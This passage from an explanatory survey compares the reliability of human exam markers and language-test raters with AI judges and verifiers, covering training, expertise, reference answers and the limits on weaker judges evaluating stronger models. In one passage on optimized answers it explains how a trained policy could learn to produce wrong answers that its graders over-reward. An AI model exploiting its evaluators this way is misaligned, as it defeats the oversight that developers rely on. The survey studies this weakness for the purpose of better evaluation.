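Eckes also looked for raters who were unexpectedly harsh or lenient towards particular candidates, an error that could reverse a preference. This pattern appeared in only 3.6% of rater-candidate pairs in writing and 2.6% in speaking, no more than chance would produce. But each rater gave an essay only three scores, so the check could detect only large departures from the expected scores. Afrin and Shihab's proof about panels of judges implies that the check also can't detect a taste that all the raters share.

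Agreement between two raters can mislead for a related reason. In another set of essays from the same German test, Raters 13 and 16 gave the same level to 12 of 20 essays, one of the better results among the pairs. Raters 13 and 3 agreed on only 5 of 21, and Rater 3 gave the higher level on all the other 16. How reliable Rater 13 looks therefore depends on the other rater in the pair. Raters 13 and 16 were the two most severe of the 18 raters, which probably explains much of their agreement, while Rater 3 was among the most lenient. Eckes calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox. He also warns that trying to maximize agreement can make ratings less valid, if raters achieve it by attending to superficial features that are easy to agree on.

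### What training changes

New raters are often too harsh at first. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes work by Weigle in which inexperienced raters marked English essays more severely than experienced raters did on some topics, until training removed the difference. Severity is harder to change among experienced raters. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) cites several studies in which training made individual raters more consistent, and one, by Lunz and O'Neill, in which retraining did not change their leniency. Eckes cites another study in which differences in severity lasted for three years.

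These results are consistent with each other if training mainly brings newcomers into the range of the established raters, without bringing the established raters closer to each other. The language tester Tim McNamara concluded that training should aim to make each rater internally consistent, and that statistical correction should handle the remaining differences between raters. That is good news for anyone who collects preference labels, because a comparison removes the differences in severity that training tends to leave.

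Training can also help people apply a mark scheme, the written criteria for awarding marks. In *Thinking about making the right mark*, Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009) compared experienced mathematics and physics examiners with graduates in the same subjects who had never taught or marked. Each subject had six examiners and six graduates. The questions came from GCSEs, the examinations pupils in England take at about 16. Everyone marked 15 answers to each question, attended a meeting of five to six hours with the principal examiner, and then marked 50 more.

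The researchers sorted the questions by the kind of thinking needed to mark them. Simple questions only require the marker to match an answer to the mark scheme or scan it for a word or number, while complex ones require the marker to evaluate what the pupil has written. On the simple questions, every group gave the same mark as the principal examiner at least 91% of the time, both before and after the meeting. The table shows how often they did so on the complex questions.

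| Markers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics examiners | 88% | 87% |
| Mathematics graduates | 79% | 87% |
| Physics examiners | 76% | 79% |
| Physics graduates | 67% | 77% |

The gap closed in mathematics after one meeting, and mostly closed in physics. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The graduates also already knew the mathematics or physics, which they probably could not have learned in five or six hours, though that was enough time to learn what earns a mark.

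Training helped more on some questions than on others. In a second experiment, Suto and colleagues gave 29 experienced biology examiners four combinations of meetings and feedback. Exact agreement with the lead examiner rose from 74% to between 77% and 80%, and no combination did significantly better than the others. Accuracy rose sharply on one question but stayed flat or fell on another, and complexity did not explain the difference.

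Language testers have tried to separate the effect of training from that of background. In an experiment by Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer, also described by Meadows and Billington, half the raters were experienced teachers of English as a foreign language and half were lay native speakers of English. Half of each group received training. All four groups reached fairly high agreement, training raised it further, and background made no detectable difference. Shohamy and colleagues advised testing organizations to put more emphasis on how they train raters than on whom they recruit.

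That advice goes further than the evidence, because the experiment measured whether raters agreed with each other, and training can teach lay people to agree by giving them the same shortcuts. Powers and Kubota studied accuracy by having experienced and inexperienced readers mark essays by business school applicants. The inexperienced readers improved markedly with training, and several had matched the experienced readers before it began. They also found signs that people who scored higher on a test of logical reasoning marked more accurately.

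### The same scripts in different hands

For a long time, British exam boards chose markers by custom, and usually wanted about three years' experience teaching the subject. A shortage of markers led researchers to test whether this experience was necessary.

Royal-Dawson and Baird (2013), in *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, recruited 57 people to mark the work of 98 pupils in a national English test for 14-year-olds. The four groups of markers were English graduates who had never taught, trainee teachers, teachers who had never marked a public examination, and people who had both taught and marked. Everyone had two days of training, then feedback on a first batch of scripts. The chief marker, who had the most experience of marking that year's test, also marked all the scripts, and his marks served as the ground truth.

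The test had thirteen short reading questions, a long piece of writing and two tasks on Shakespeare. The first three columns of figures below give the average correlation between a marker's scores and the chief marker's.

| Group | Whole test | Shakespeare, reading | Shakespeare, writing | Average gap in total mark (out of 100) | Same final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English graduates (17) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 7.0 | 59% |
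| Trainee teachers (16) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 6.5 | 61% |
| Teachers (15) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 6.1 | 63% |
| Experienced markers (9) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 6.9 | 59% |

The groups' correlations did not differ significantly on the short reading questions or the long piece of writing. The graduates did worse than the experienced markers on both Shakespeare tasks, as did the trainees on the Shakespeare reading task. Teachers who had never marked before did about as well as the experienced markers on every task.

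The last two columns show no clear advantage for experienced markers. They and the graduates missed the chief marker's total by almost the same amount and matched the chief marker's final level equally often. Royal-Dawson and Baird therefore conclude that graduates can do most of this marking. Their conclusion is reasonable for a school that wants to know a pupil's level.

For preference labels, the correlations matter more. The gap in marks includes differences in severity, which cancel in a comparison, while a correlation ignores constant severity and reflects how well a marker puts pupils in order. If the marks of two markers follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution with correlation $r$, the chance that both put a random pair of scripts in the same order is

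$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For the whole test, this gives about 85% for a typical graduate and 87% for a typical experienced marker. For the Shakespeare reading task, it gives about 78% and 83%. If the number of labels needed grows as $1/(c_k - \tfrac12)^2$, graduates would have to supply about a third more labels on that task to match experienced markers.

Needing a third more labels matters little if graduates cost less, but the calculation assumes that their extra mistakes were random. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that the graduates didn't know what teachers expect from 14-year-olds who have studied the play in class, and people who lack the same knowledge may well make the same mistakes. Testing this would require correlating the graduates' errors with each other's, as Kohli did for language models, but the study reports only how closely each marker's scores matched the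 chief's.

The averages also hide large differences between markers. On the Shakespeare reading task, the graduates' correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 and the experienced markers' from 0.82 to 0.89, so the best graduate did slightly better than the best experienced marker. Experience mainly ruled out poor marking, although part of this may be selection, since exam boards don't invite poor markers back.

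Meadows and Billington (2010) found much the same in a larger experiment, reported in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*. They had 359 people mark 199 partial scripts from GCSE English. The markers were 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 undergraduates in English and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. Overall, the four groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but not more consistent than the trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners.

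Different groups of raters had trouble with different questions, and surface features such as the number of marks available did not predict which ones. This makes it harder to assign easy items to cheap evaluators, because someone must first find out which items are easy for each group.

The contrast between kinds of question is sharper in biology. Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, used 23 questions from an International GCSE, a version of the examination for schools around the world. They recruited five groups of seven to nine people. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 42 markers, but the groups add up to 41.) Everyone practiced on at least 15 answers to each question, and those who fell short of a set accuracy marked ten more. They then marked 50 answers to each. On average, the groups gave exactly the principal examiner's mark this often:

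- experienced examiners, 94%
- biology teachers who had never marked, 92%
- biology graduates with no experience of teaching or marking, 89%
- graduates in other subjects, 88%
- people without a degree, 87%

The top and bottom groups differ by seven percentage points overall. Thirteen of the questions needed only matching or simple scanning, and all five groups marked these almost perfectly. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the other ten questions, where the gap would be about 16 points.

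Suto and Nádas found that a marker's highest level of education in any subject best predicted accuracy on the complex questions. Education in a relevant subject came next, followed by teaching experience and marking experience. They suggest that the main skill is following instructions and reading a mark scheme as its writer intended, which graduates in any subject can usually do. But marking experience correlated with general education in this sample, and the two are hard to separate with only about eight people in a group. The ranking also applies only to people who have a mark scheme. Without one, knowing biology would presumably matter more.

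Knowledge of a neighboring subject may also partly prepare someone to mark. Pointer found in *Who should mark our science exams?* that GCSE science markers seemed equally well suited to marking biology, chemistry and physics, even on scripts chosen because they were hard to mark.

Royal-Dawson and Baird propose a way to match markers to questions. If the mark scheme can list every acceptable answer, a machine or any trained person can do the marking. If it can't, the marker needs to know the subject, and if the question also depends heavily on what pupils covered in class, the marker should be a teacher. Many of the outputs that AI developers want judged, such as long explanations, plans and proofs, are ones for which no mark scheme could list every acceptable answer. The biology results suggest that evaluators differ most on work of this kind.

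### Whether raters need to master the language

A "non-expert" in a language test usually knows the language very well. Shohamy's lay raters, for example, were native English speakers with no training as language teachers, but they could understand everything a learner wrote and notice most of the mistakes. When such people rate as reliably as professionals, we can infer little about raters who know the language less well than the candidate does.

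Some lay raters also have relevant knowledge that teachers lack. Doctors, for example, are laypeople in language teaching but good judges of whether a colleague would be understood on a ward. Meadows and Billington describe a study in which doctors rated how well 20 candidates communicated in an English test for health professionals. All but one of the doctors used the scale in much the same way as the test's trained raters, and if anything they were slightly more lenient.

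Brown also compared experienced teachers of Japanese with tourism workers as raters on a test of spoken Japanese for tour guides in Australia. The two groups were equally severe and consistent overall, although individual severity varied more among the tourism workers. But the teachers were harsher on grammar, vocabulary and fluency, while the tourism workers were harsher on pronunciation.

If teachers and tourism workers also weigh qualities such as grammar and accent differently when they compare two speakers, they will sometimes choose different winners. Teachers might prefer a guide with perfect grammar and a strong accent to one with flawed grammar and a slight accent, while tourism workers might prefer the reverse. Either choice could be a mistake in Coyne's sense only if the designers had first decided what the label should measure. Brown judged both groups suitable as raters.

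At the other extreme, people can sometimes mark work in subjects they have little specialist knowledge of. Royal-Dawson and Baird cite a trial in which markers who were not French specialists marked selected items from a GCSE French listening paper with very few errors. Non-specialists also managed selected chemistry items. The organizers had picked questions with short, closed answers, so markers only had to check each answer against a list. The same people might not have been able to judge an essay in French.

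None of these comparisons covers a rater who must judge open-ended language above their own level, which is the case most like that of an outmatched AI evaluator. They involve native speakers who judge learners and generalists who check short answers.

### One senior examiner against several junior ones

Every accuracy figure from the school experiments depends on the senior examiner being right. Royal-Dawson and Baird say that the chief marker's mark is the true one by definition, because no one in the system has higher authority. According to *Review of double marking research* (2014), none of the boards then offering general qualifications in England had two examiners mark each script independently. Instead, the boards checked samples of each examiner's marking against a senior colleague's. Where two independent marks count equally, a candidate may have no single true score.

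Exam records allow a partial check on senior examiners' marks. English exam boards include a few scripts that senior examiners have already marked in each ordinary examiner's pile, without identifying them. The exam board OCR had 10,786 such scripts from 724 papers between 2015 and 2018, each marked by at least five ordinary examiners. OCR also had the same candidates' results in other examinations. If a mark reflects real achievement, it should tend to correlate with those results.

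On average, the senior examiner's mark correlated at 0.761 with the candidate's other results, and the mean of the ordinary examiners' marks correlated at 0.778. The averaged marks' advantage was tiny in science and mathematics (0.793 against 0.788) and larger in essay-based and other subjects (0.771 against 0.744). A single ordinary examiner did clearly worse than the senior one, two did very slightly worse, and three or more did better.

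The jury theorem predicts this for competent people whose errors are partly independent. The result is also encouraging about the quality of the individual marks, because the averages included marks from examiners whom the board later stopped for inaccurate marking.

Another possible explanation is that ordinary examiners respond more than senior ones to signs of general ability, such as fluent prose. Fluency probably helps candidates in most examinations, and averaging marks would not remove a bias towards it that the examiners share. That bias would raise the correlation with other results without making the mark a better measure of, for example, historical knowledge. The larger gain in essay subjects is equally consistent with this explanation and the simpler one, that essays are hard to mark and extra opinions help. A comparison with a second test of the same subject would better distinguish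 the two.

Even so, the senior mark is unlikely to be perfect. The trend across all the papers suggests that, on a paper with four 20-mark questions, the senior mark and the pooled mark would differ by about 3.3 marks out of 80. Some of the error that the experiments attribute to junior markers must therefore be the senior examiner's. This probably makes all the markers look less accurate than they are. It may also favour the experienced markers, who have spent years learning to mark the way senior examiners do.

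### Ordinary pupils and optimized answers

All the markers in the main school experiments prepared before marking the test scripts. Even the biology markers without degrees had practiced on the questions and had an expert's mark scheme. Their 87% therefore measures what a person can do with an expert's help, much as an LLM judge's score with a reference answer measures the judge and the reference together. A crowdworker choosing between two answers about a drug dose often has neither a mark scheme nor practice.

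The scripts also came from ordinary pupils, who vary so much that their scripts are easy to rank. Meadows and Billington's review illustrates the general rule with an IQ test, which is more reliable for a random sample of adults than for rocket scientists, because the rocket scientists' scores are so close together.

Suppose that on the Shakespeare reading task the chief marker's marks are the truth and other markers add random errors of a fixed size. If the pupils' true marks were half as spread out, the correlation of the graduates' marks with the chief marker's would fall from 0.78 to about 0.53, and that of the experienced markers' from 0.86 to about 0.64. The graduates would then put 68% of pairs in the right order and the experienced markers 72%. Both groups would be just as skilled, but the graduates would need about 2.6 times as many independent labels as before. Something similar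 happens when developers collect labels on an improved model, if most of its answers are now about equally good.

Pupils also don't adapt to their markers as a policy does. Teachers prepare classes for the mark scheme, but each pupil sits the paper once and can't try thousands of variations on the same markers to see which scores best. A marker's consistent error therefore affects only the pupils whose answers happen to trigger it. A policy trained on marks from Suto and Nádas's non-graduates would have few errors to exploit in the thirteen simple questions, where they almost always gave the right mark. On the ten complex ones, they probably departed from the principal examiner's mark on more than a quarter of answers. If they tended to be too generous to the same kind of wrong answer, the policy could learn to produce it, and their accuracy on pupils' work would overstate their accuracy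 on the policy's.

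## Whether one must be able to do a task in order to judge it

Suto and Nádas's markers without degrees probably could not have answered some of the biology questions they marked, but they had practice and a mark scheme. Developers often ask evaluators to compare AI outputs without practice or a mark scheme, assuming that judging is easier than doing, which is true only for some tasks.

### The argument that judging is easier

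The usual argument has three premises:

1. Producing a good answer means searching through an enormous number of possible answers.
2. Judging means examining only the one answer that someone else has found.
3. Examining one answer takes less ability than finding it.

If all three hold, a judge can be less able than the performer.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks without a checkable answer, adds that anyone with a reliable test also has a way to do the task, which is to propose answers until one passes. For example, someone who can only divide can still factor 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on, reaching 83 on the 82nd attempt. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, the same method would take far too long, and only that search time separates someone who can judge an answer from someone who can produce one. Whether a clever method can always avoid the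 search is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

This supports the third premise only for a judge who already has a reliable test. Some people fail at a task because finding an answer takes too long, and others because they wouldn't recognize a right answer. Someone who has never studied chemistry could spend forever proposing ways to make a drug without knowing which would work, and the argument doesn't establish how well that person can judge.

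The second premise also fails for some tasks. To say whether a chess move is the best one available, a judge has to consider the alternatives, which means doing much of the search needed to find the move. Similarly, a diagnosis implies that one disease explains the symptoms better than others would, and a judge who can't think of the other diseases can't assess that claim.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that when the test is only approximate, such as a reader's sense of which story is better, choosing among candidates raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Expected quality rises only if the judge does better than chance on those candidates.

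Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps between producing and judging. A computational gap exists when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, and a factual gap when a fact is easier to recognize than to recall. An aesthetic gap exists when people can recognize great prose that they could never write.

A diner who can't cook is still the best authority on whether they enjoyed a meal, which is an aesthetic judgment. But they can't taste how much salt it contains to the gram, or whether it carries salmonella. A cook trained only on diners' verdicts would learn to make food that tastes good, but would learn about safety only when somebody fell ill.

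### Tasks with a short certificate

Factoring is easy to judge because the answer is its own certificate, a short piece of evidence that a simple procedure can check. A child who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if a far more able person or machine found the factors. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. The proof covers models that score an answer by how much training has changed its probability. Training can make every correct answer score higher than every incorrect one while raising the probability of correct answers by no more than a constant factor. Suppose a model must find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network exactly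 once and returns to the start. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a valid route before training and the factor is 10, it could learn to judge routes reliably and still have at most a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of writing a valid one.

Sometimes only one of the two verdicts can be backed by evidence that is easy to check. An input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but no single input can prove that it has none. A reviewer who can run the code therefore needs little skill to confirm a reported bug, and much more to conclude that the code is sound. A reviewer who only reads the code has to work out what the computer would do at each step, which may be as hard as writing the program.

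A proof is meant to let others check a claim. Software can do this if every step is written in a formal language, but ordinary proofs skip steps, which the reader has to fill in. A reader who wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps will accept a valid proof of 100 steps only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. To accept 90% of such proofs, the reader would have to wrongly object to only about one valid step in a thousand. Checking a long proof can therefore require great accuracy, even though the reader doesn't have to find the proof.

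Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for these differences in language models. They ran 37 open models on nine tasks and had models judge answers as correct or incorrect. To measure how useful a verifier was, they calculated its gain, the improvement in accuracy if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

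Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Then $0.36/(0.36+0.18) \approx 67\%$ of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 27 points. If the verifier accepted 60% of incorrect answers, the gain would be only 10 points.

Gains were larger on Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle of assigning true or false to variables to satisfy a list of conditions), and two sets of school mathematics problems. They were smaller on questions about science, social science and common knowledge. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it.

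There is also a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), despite their claim that nothing comparable exists, though it saves less work than in Sudoku. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that one can multiply both the claimed product and the original matrices by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails each test at least half the time, so ten tests miss it less than once in a thousand. A judge who doesn't know this method has to redo the multiplication, so how easy a task is to judge depends partly on what the judge knows.

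### Recognizing facts

Facts rarely come with a proof that a judge can check, but a judge may still recognize a fact it can't recall. Davidson and colleagues tested this by inventing 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and training eight open models on sentences that stated them. After each round of training, they checked whether each model could supply the answer, accept the correct answer, and reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could supply them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to supply answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them faded more slowly.

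GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when asked about real share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When a fact had little coverage on the web, the models could neither supply nor recognize it. With more coverage they could recognize it, and with still more they could also supply it. A model's advantage in judging answers over supplying them is therefore largest for facts it has partly learned.

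The advantage also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues point out that a judge can rule out "Banana" as France's capital far more easily than "London", and that a good policy's mistakes will be more like "London". Lu and colleagues had verifiers judge real mistakes by other models, which may be why they found small gains on factual questions.

Models are worse at judging facts that have been updated. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and continued training, the models began to give the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If the fact were a drug dose, a model that accepted both could give the current dose itself but would have no good basis for preferring an answer that used it over one that used the old dose.

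### Judging by redoing the task

A judge without a certificate can try to solve the problem and choose the output that matches its own solution. Suppose it solves a fraction $s$ of problems and then always chooses correctly. On the rest, it picks the better output with probability $q$. Its competence is

$$c = s + (1-s)\,q$$

If the judge's wrong answers match neither output, it has to guess, so $q = \tfrac12$ and $c$ is above one half for any $s$ above zero. A judge that could solve one problem in five would choose correctly 60% of the time. But if the judge makes the same mistakes as the policy, it will prefer the wrong output whenever it fails, so $q = 0$ and $c = s$. It then has to solve more than half the problems to do better than chance.

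Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how judges perform on questions they can't answer. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and worked with experts to write 160 new ones about business and finance, at about an hour per question. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three analysts with finance degrees, who could consult a human-written solution, marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. After removing answers without a clear verdict, the researchers built 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

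They then had five of the models choose the correct answer in each pair with no reference answer, with one the model had written itself, or with the human-written one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. The percentages are the share of pairs judged correctly, calculated from kappa by assuming that the correct answer came first about half the time.

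| Reference answer | GPT-4o could answer the question | GPT-4o could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 (89%) | 0.30 (65%) |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.86 (93%) | 0.16 (58%) |
| Human-written | 0.92 (96%) | 0.83 (92%) |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's accuracy was 24 points lower on the questions it couldn't answer than on those it could. An average would hide most of this gap, since a judge with these two accuracies who could answer 70% of questions would be right on about 82% of pairs. The questions it couldn't answer would need nearly seven times as many independent labels as the others, by the rule that the number needed grows as $1/(c_k-\tfrac12)^2$. Asking the same judge repeatedly may not supply independent labels, since each verdict in the study was already the majority of five attempts.

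Writing its own reference helped GPT-4o judge questions it could answer and apparently hurt it on the others, probably because it compared both outputs with a wrong solution. The other judges also did worse on questions they couldn't answer. On those questions, Phi-4 had a kappa of −0.08, which corresponds to agreement on about 46% of pairs and is indistinguishable from guessing.

Human-written references restored GPT-4o's accuracy to 92% on the same questions, so it is unlikely that these questions were simply harder for everybody to judge. However, the analysts had those references too, so a mistake in a reference would have made both the judge and the analysts wrong without making them disagree. Krumdick and colleagues had each new solution checked at least twice to guard against this. Favoritism may also explain some of the drop, since the pairs included the judges' own answers, and models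 were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they had written it.

A good reference can make up for a large gap in ability. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o, a much larger model, did with model-written ones. Even on questions Qwen couldn't answer, its agreement with the analysts had a kappa of 0.63 when it was given a human-written reference.

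The correctness of these references mattered most. References written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people worked about as well as human-written ones, while a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. People do use wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions were incorrect or inconsistent.

### Mathematics and code

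*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can identify correct answers to hard questions. Its 350 pairs of answers come from questions that GPT-4o, asked several times, sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer in much the same style. The judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if its verdicts favor the correct answer overall. A judge that picked an answer at random each time would score 25% on average.

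GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and o3-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 80.9% at its highest setting. Four of the judges also solved the problems themselves. This table shows three of those judges' results, first for solving and then for judging.

| Model | All problems | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6%, 56.6% | 58.9%, 75.0% | 73.8%, 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6%, 64.3% | 60.7%, 66.1% | 88.1%, 64.3% |
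| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3%, 47.1% | 37.5%, 64.3% | 64.3%, 26.2% |

Overall, the models were about as good at judging answers as at solving the problems. For GPT-4o, the formula predicts this if $q$ is close to zero, which is likely because GPT-4o itself wrote the wrong answer in every pair. When Claude wrote the pairs instead, its score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

The judges did better than the solvers in mathematics, perhaps because a mistake in a written calculation is easier to spot than to avoid. They did worse in coding, and Tan and colleagues conclude that code is harder to evaluate than to write.

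The coding comparison is less decisive than it looks, because it rests on 42 problems and the solver had to be right only once per problem, while the judge had to be right in both orders. If verdicts in the two orders were independent, GPT-4o's 59.5% would correspond to about 77% on a single comparison, slightly better than its solving. Gemini's 26.2% would correspond to only about 51%, so it could hardly tell a working program from a broken one by reading them, even though it could write a working program for most of these problems.

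The scores are now much higher. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 when they reason before answering. These figures average the two orders, which is more lenient than the original scoring. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 70.1%.

Reasoning helps an evaluator partly by giving it room to redo the problem. The score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, rose from 65.6% to 84.0% when it could write out its thinking first, although the second figure comes from showing each pair in only one order.

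A reference answer can replace much of that work. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which answer a question about a text in one step without writing any reasoning. On their own, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. When they were given a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, eleven scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. The weakest rose to 88.0%, because it only had to check whether two final answers agreed instead of solving the problem.

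Giving the judge a reference works less well when there is no single final answer. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, a reference lowered the score of the best decision model from 87.0% to 81.8%. Many responses in that test differ in ways that a short reference probably doesn't cover.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the argument for it is valid. Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, found that some models' scores dropped by as much as 65.5 percentage points when solutions needed sound reasoning at every step as well as a correct answer. A single model judging the whole solution was not reliable enough, so they used separate judges for different kinds of mistake, such as a gap in the logic or a claim based on a few examples.

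### Law and medicine

Legal writing cannot be graded by checking it against a final answer, and there is little evidence on judging it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave three language models the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models scored between 70 and 74 on the multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the examiners expected more than 90. Another model's grades differed substantially from the human committee's.

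That fits the view that a judge needs the candidate's knowledge, but it doesn't prove that view. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are well behind those of late 2026. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* also describes adjudication as an act of interpretation, so some of the divergence could reflect a different standard rather than missing knowledge.

*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) studied solver models, which decide whether a conclusion follows from clinical information, and verifiers, which judge whether the solvers' reasoning is valid. Verifiers often scored above 70% even where solvers scored below 50%. Their accuracy was 98–100% on problems about what had caused an outcome, but only 20–60% on problems that required combining several pieces of information.

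The first of these results may look better than it is. If a solver is right only 30% of the time, a verifier that rejects every answer scores 70%. The near-perfect scores on problems about causes are harder to explain this way, unless the solvers were almost always right or almost always wrong. A verifier can check those problems against explicit rules, such as the rule that a causal claim must rest on a comparison group. A doctor reviewing a colleague's diagnosis usually has to ask what else could explain the symptoms, which is closer to the problems on which verifiers did poorly. A biopsy or the patient's recovery may later show whether the diagnosis was right, but usually too late for the person labeling it to use.

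### Whether weak performers are weak judges

People who are better at a task also seem to be better at judging it. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students a grammar test. Some weeks later, they asked the top and bottom quarters to grade five other students' tests. The grades that the bottom quarter gave had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter. Converted to pairs, these correlations correspond to putting about 62% of pairs in the right order for the bottom quarter and 73% for the top.

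The paper is famous for a different finding, that the weakest students greatly overestimated their own scores. Critics have argued that much of this is a statistical artifact. If people's estimates of themselves are noisy and most people think they are above average, the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves most, even if they have as much insight into their own ability as everyone else. This criticism doesn't apply in the same way to the grading result, which compares judgments of other people's work with an answer key, but that result is limited by its sample of only 36 graders.

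Judging grammar also requires the same knowledge as writing grammatically, because one has to know a rule to see that a sentence breaks it.

Peer grading in online courses suggests a weaker link between doing a task well and judging it well. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Huang and colleagues (2013) analyzed about 63,000 grades that students gave each other in a Coursera course on interface design. Students who did better on the assignments tended to be more reliable graders. But most of the improvement in the final grades came from correcting for how harsh each grader was, which would make no difference if one person compared two pieces of work. The students also had a rubric, and a grader's own ability seems to matter less when there is one, as with the biology markers.

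### How much less able a judge can be

The evidence suggests roughly the following allowances for a judge who works alone, except where the table mentions a reference.

| Task | What the judge has to do | How much less able the judge can be |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring, Sudoku, formal proofs | Follow a mechanical check | Almost without limit |
| Saying whether a dish tastes good | Report a reaction | Without limit, but only about taste |
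| Problems with one final answer and a correct reference | Compare two answers | Much less able: the weakest decision model still scored 88% |
| Mathematics without a reference | Find a slip or redo the problem | Somewhat: GPT-4o solved 59% and judged 75% |
| Facts | Recognize the right answer | Slightly, and mainly for half-learned facts |
| Code read without running it | Work out what the program does | Little or not at all |
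| Grammar, diagnosis, legal argument | Apply the performer's knowledge | Probably little, on limited evidence |

These allowances also depend on how hard the problem is and how good the performer is. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge samples of each other's solutions. On easy problems, a model's solving ability made little difference to how well it judged. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On hard problems, it improved with solving ability only above a threshold.

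Harder problems mainly made verifiers reject correct solutions, as one would expect if they couldn't follow long proofs. Whether they caught an incorrect solution depended more on which model had written it, because stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. Discarding the answers that GPT-4o rejected therefore helped weak models more than strong ones, and it closed 75.7% of the performance gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B.

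Zhou and colleagues found that when the solver was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes improved the results no more than Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither helped much. A policy can also improve in training until its judge helps little, because it no longer makes the mistakes that the judge can detect.

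## The limit on judging a system more able than the judge

Developers often have to evaluate a new model with a judge that would do worse on the same questions, such as an older model or a crowdworker. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that such a judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, however many answers it scores.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

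Suppose a model answers a question drawn at random. Its true score $s$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge's score $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict on the same answer, also 1 or 0. (The same setup covers safe and unsafe answers, or wins and losses against a rival.) Let $b$ be the model's true accuracy, $p$ the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and $q$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The agreement rate and the judge bias are then

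$$AG = bp + (1-b)q, \qquad JB = E[\tilde s] - E[s] = (1-b)(1-q) - b(1-p)$$

The bias is the share of answers the judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. The disagreement rate, $1 - AG$, is the sum of these two shares.

Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. Models A and B are each right on every question the judge gets right, and on some that the judge gets wrong.

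| Share of questions | Judge's answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | right | right, accepted | right, accepted |
| 5% | wrong | right, rejected | right, rejected |
| 5% | wrong | right, rejected | wrong, accepted |
| 10% | wrong | wrong, accepted | wrong, accepted |
| True score | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Judge's score | | 90% | 95% |

If a judge is right on 80% of questions, a perfect model would score 80% and a copy of the judge would score 100%. The better model gets the lower score because a model loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when each question has two possible answers, this reversal happens in any group of models that are right wherever the judge is.

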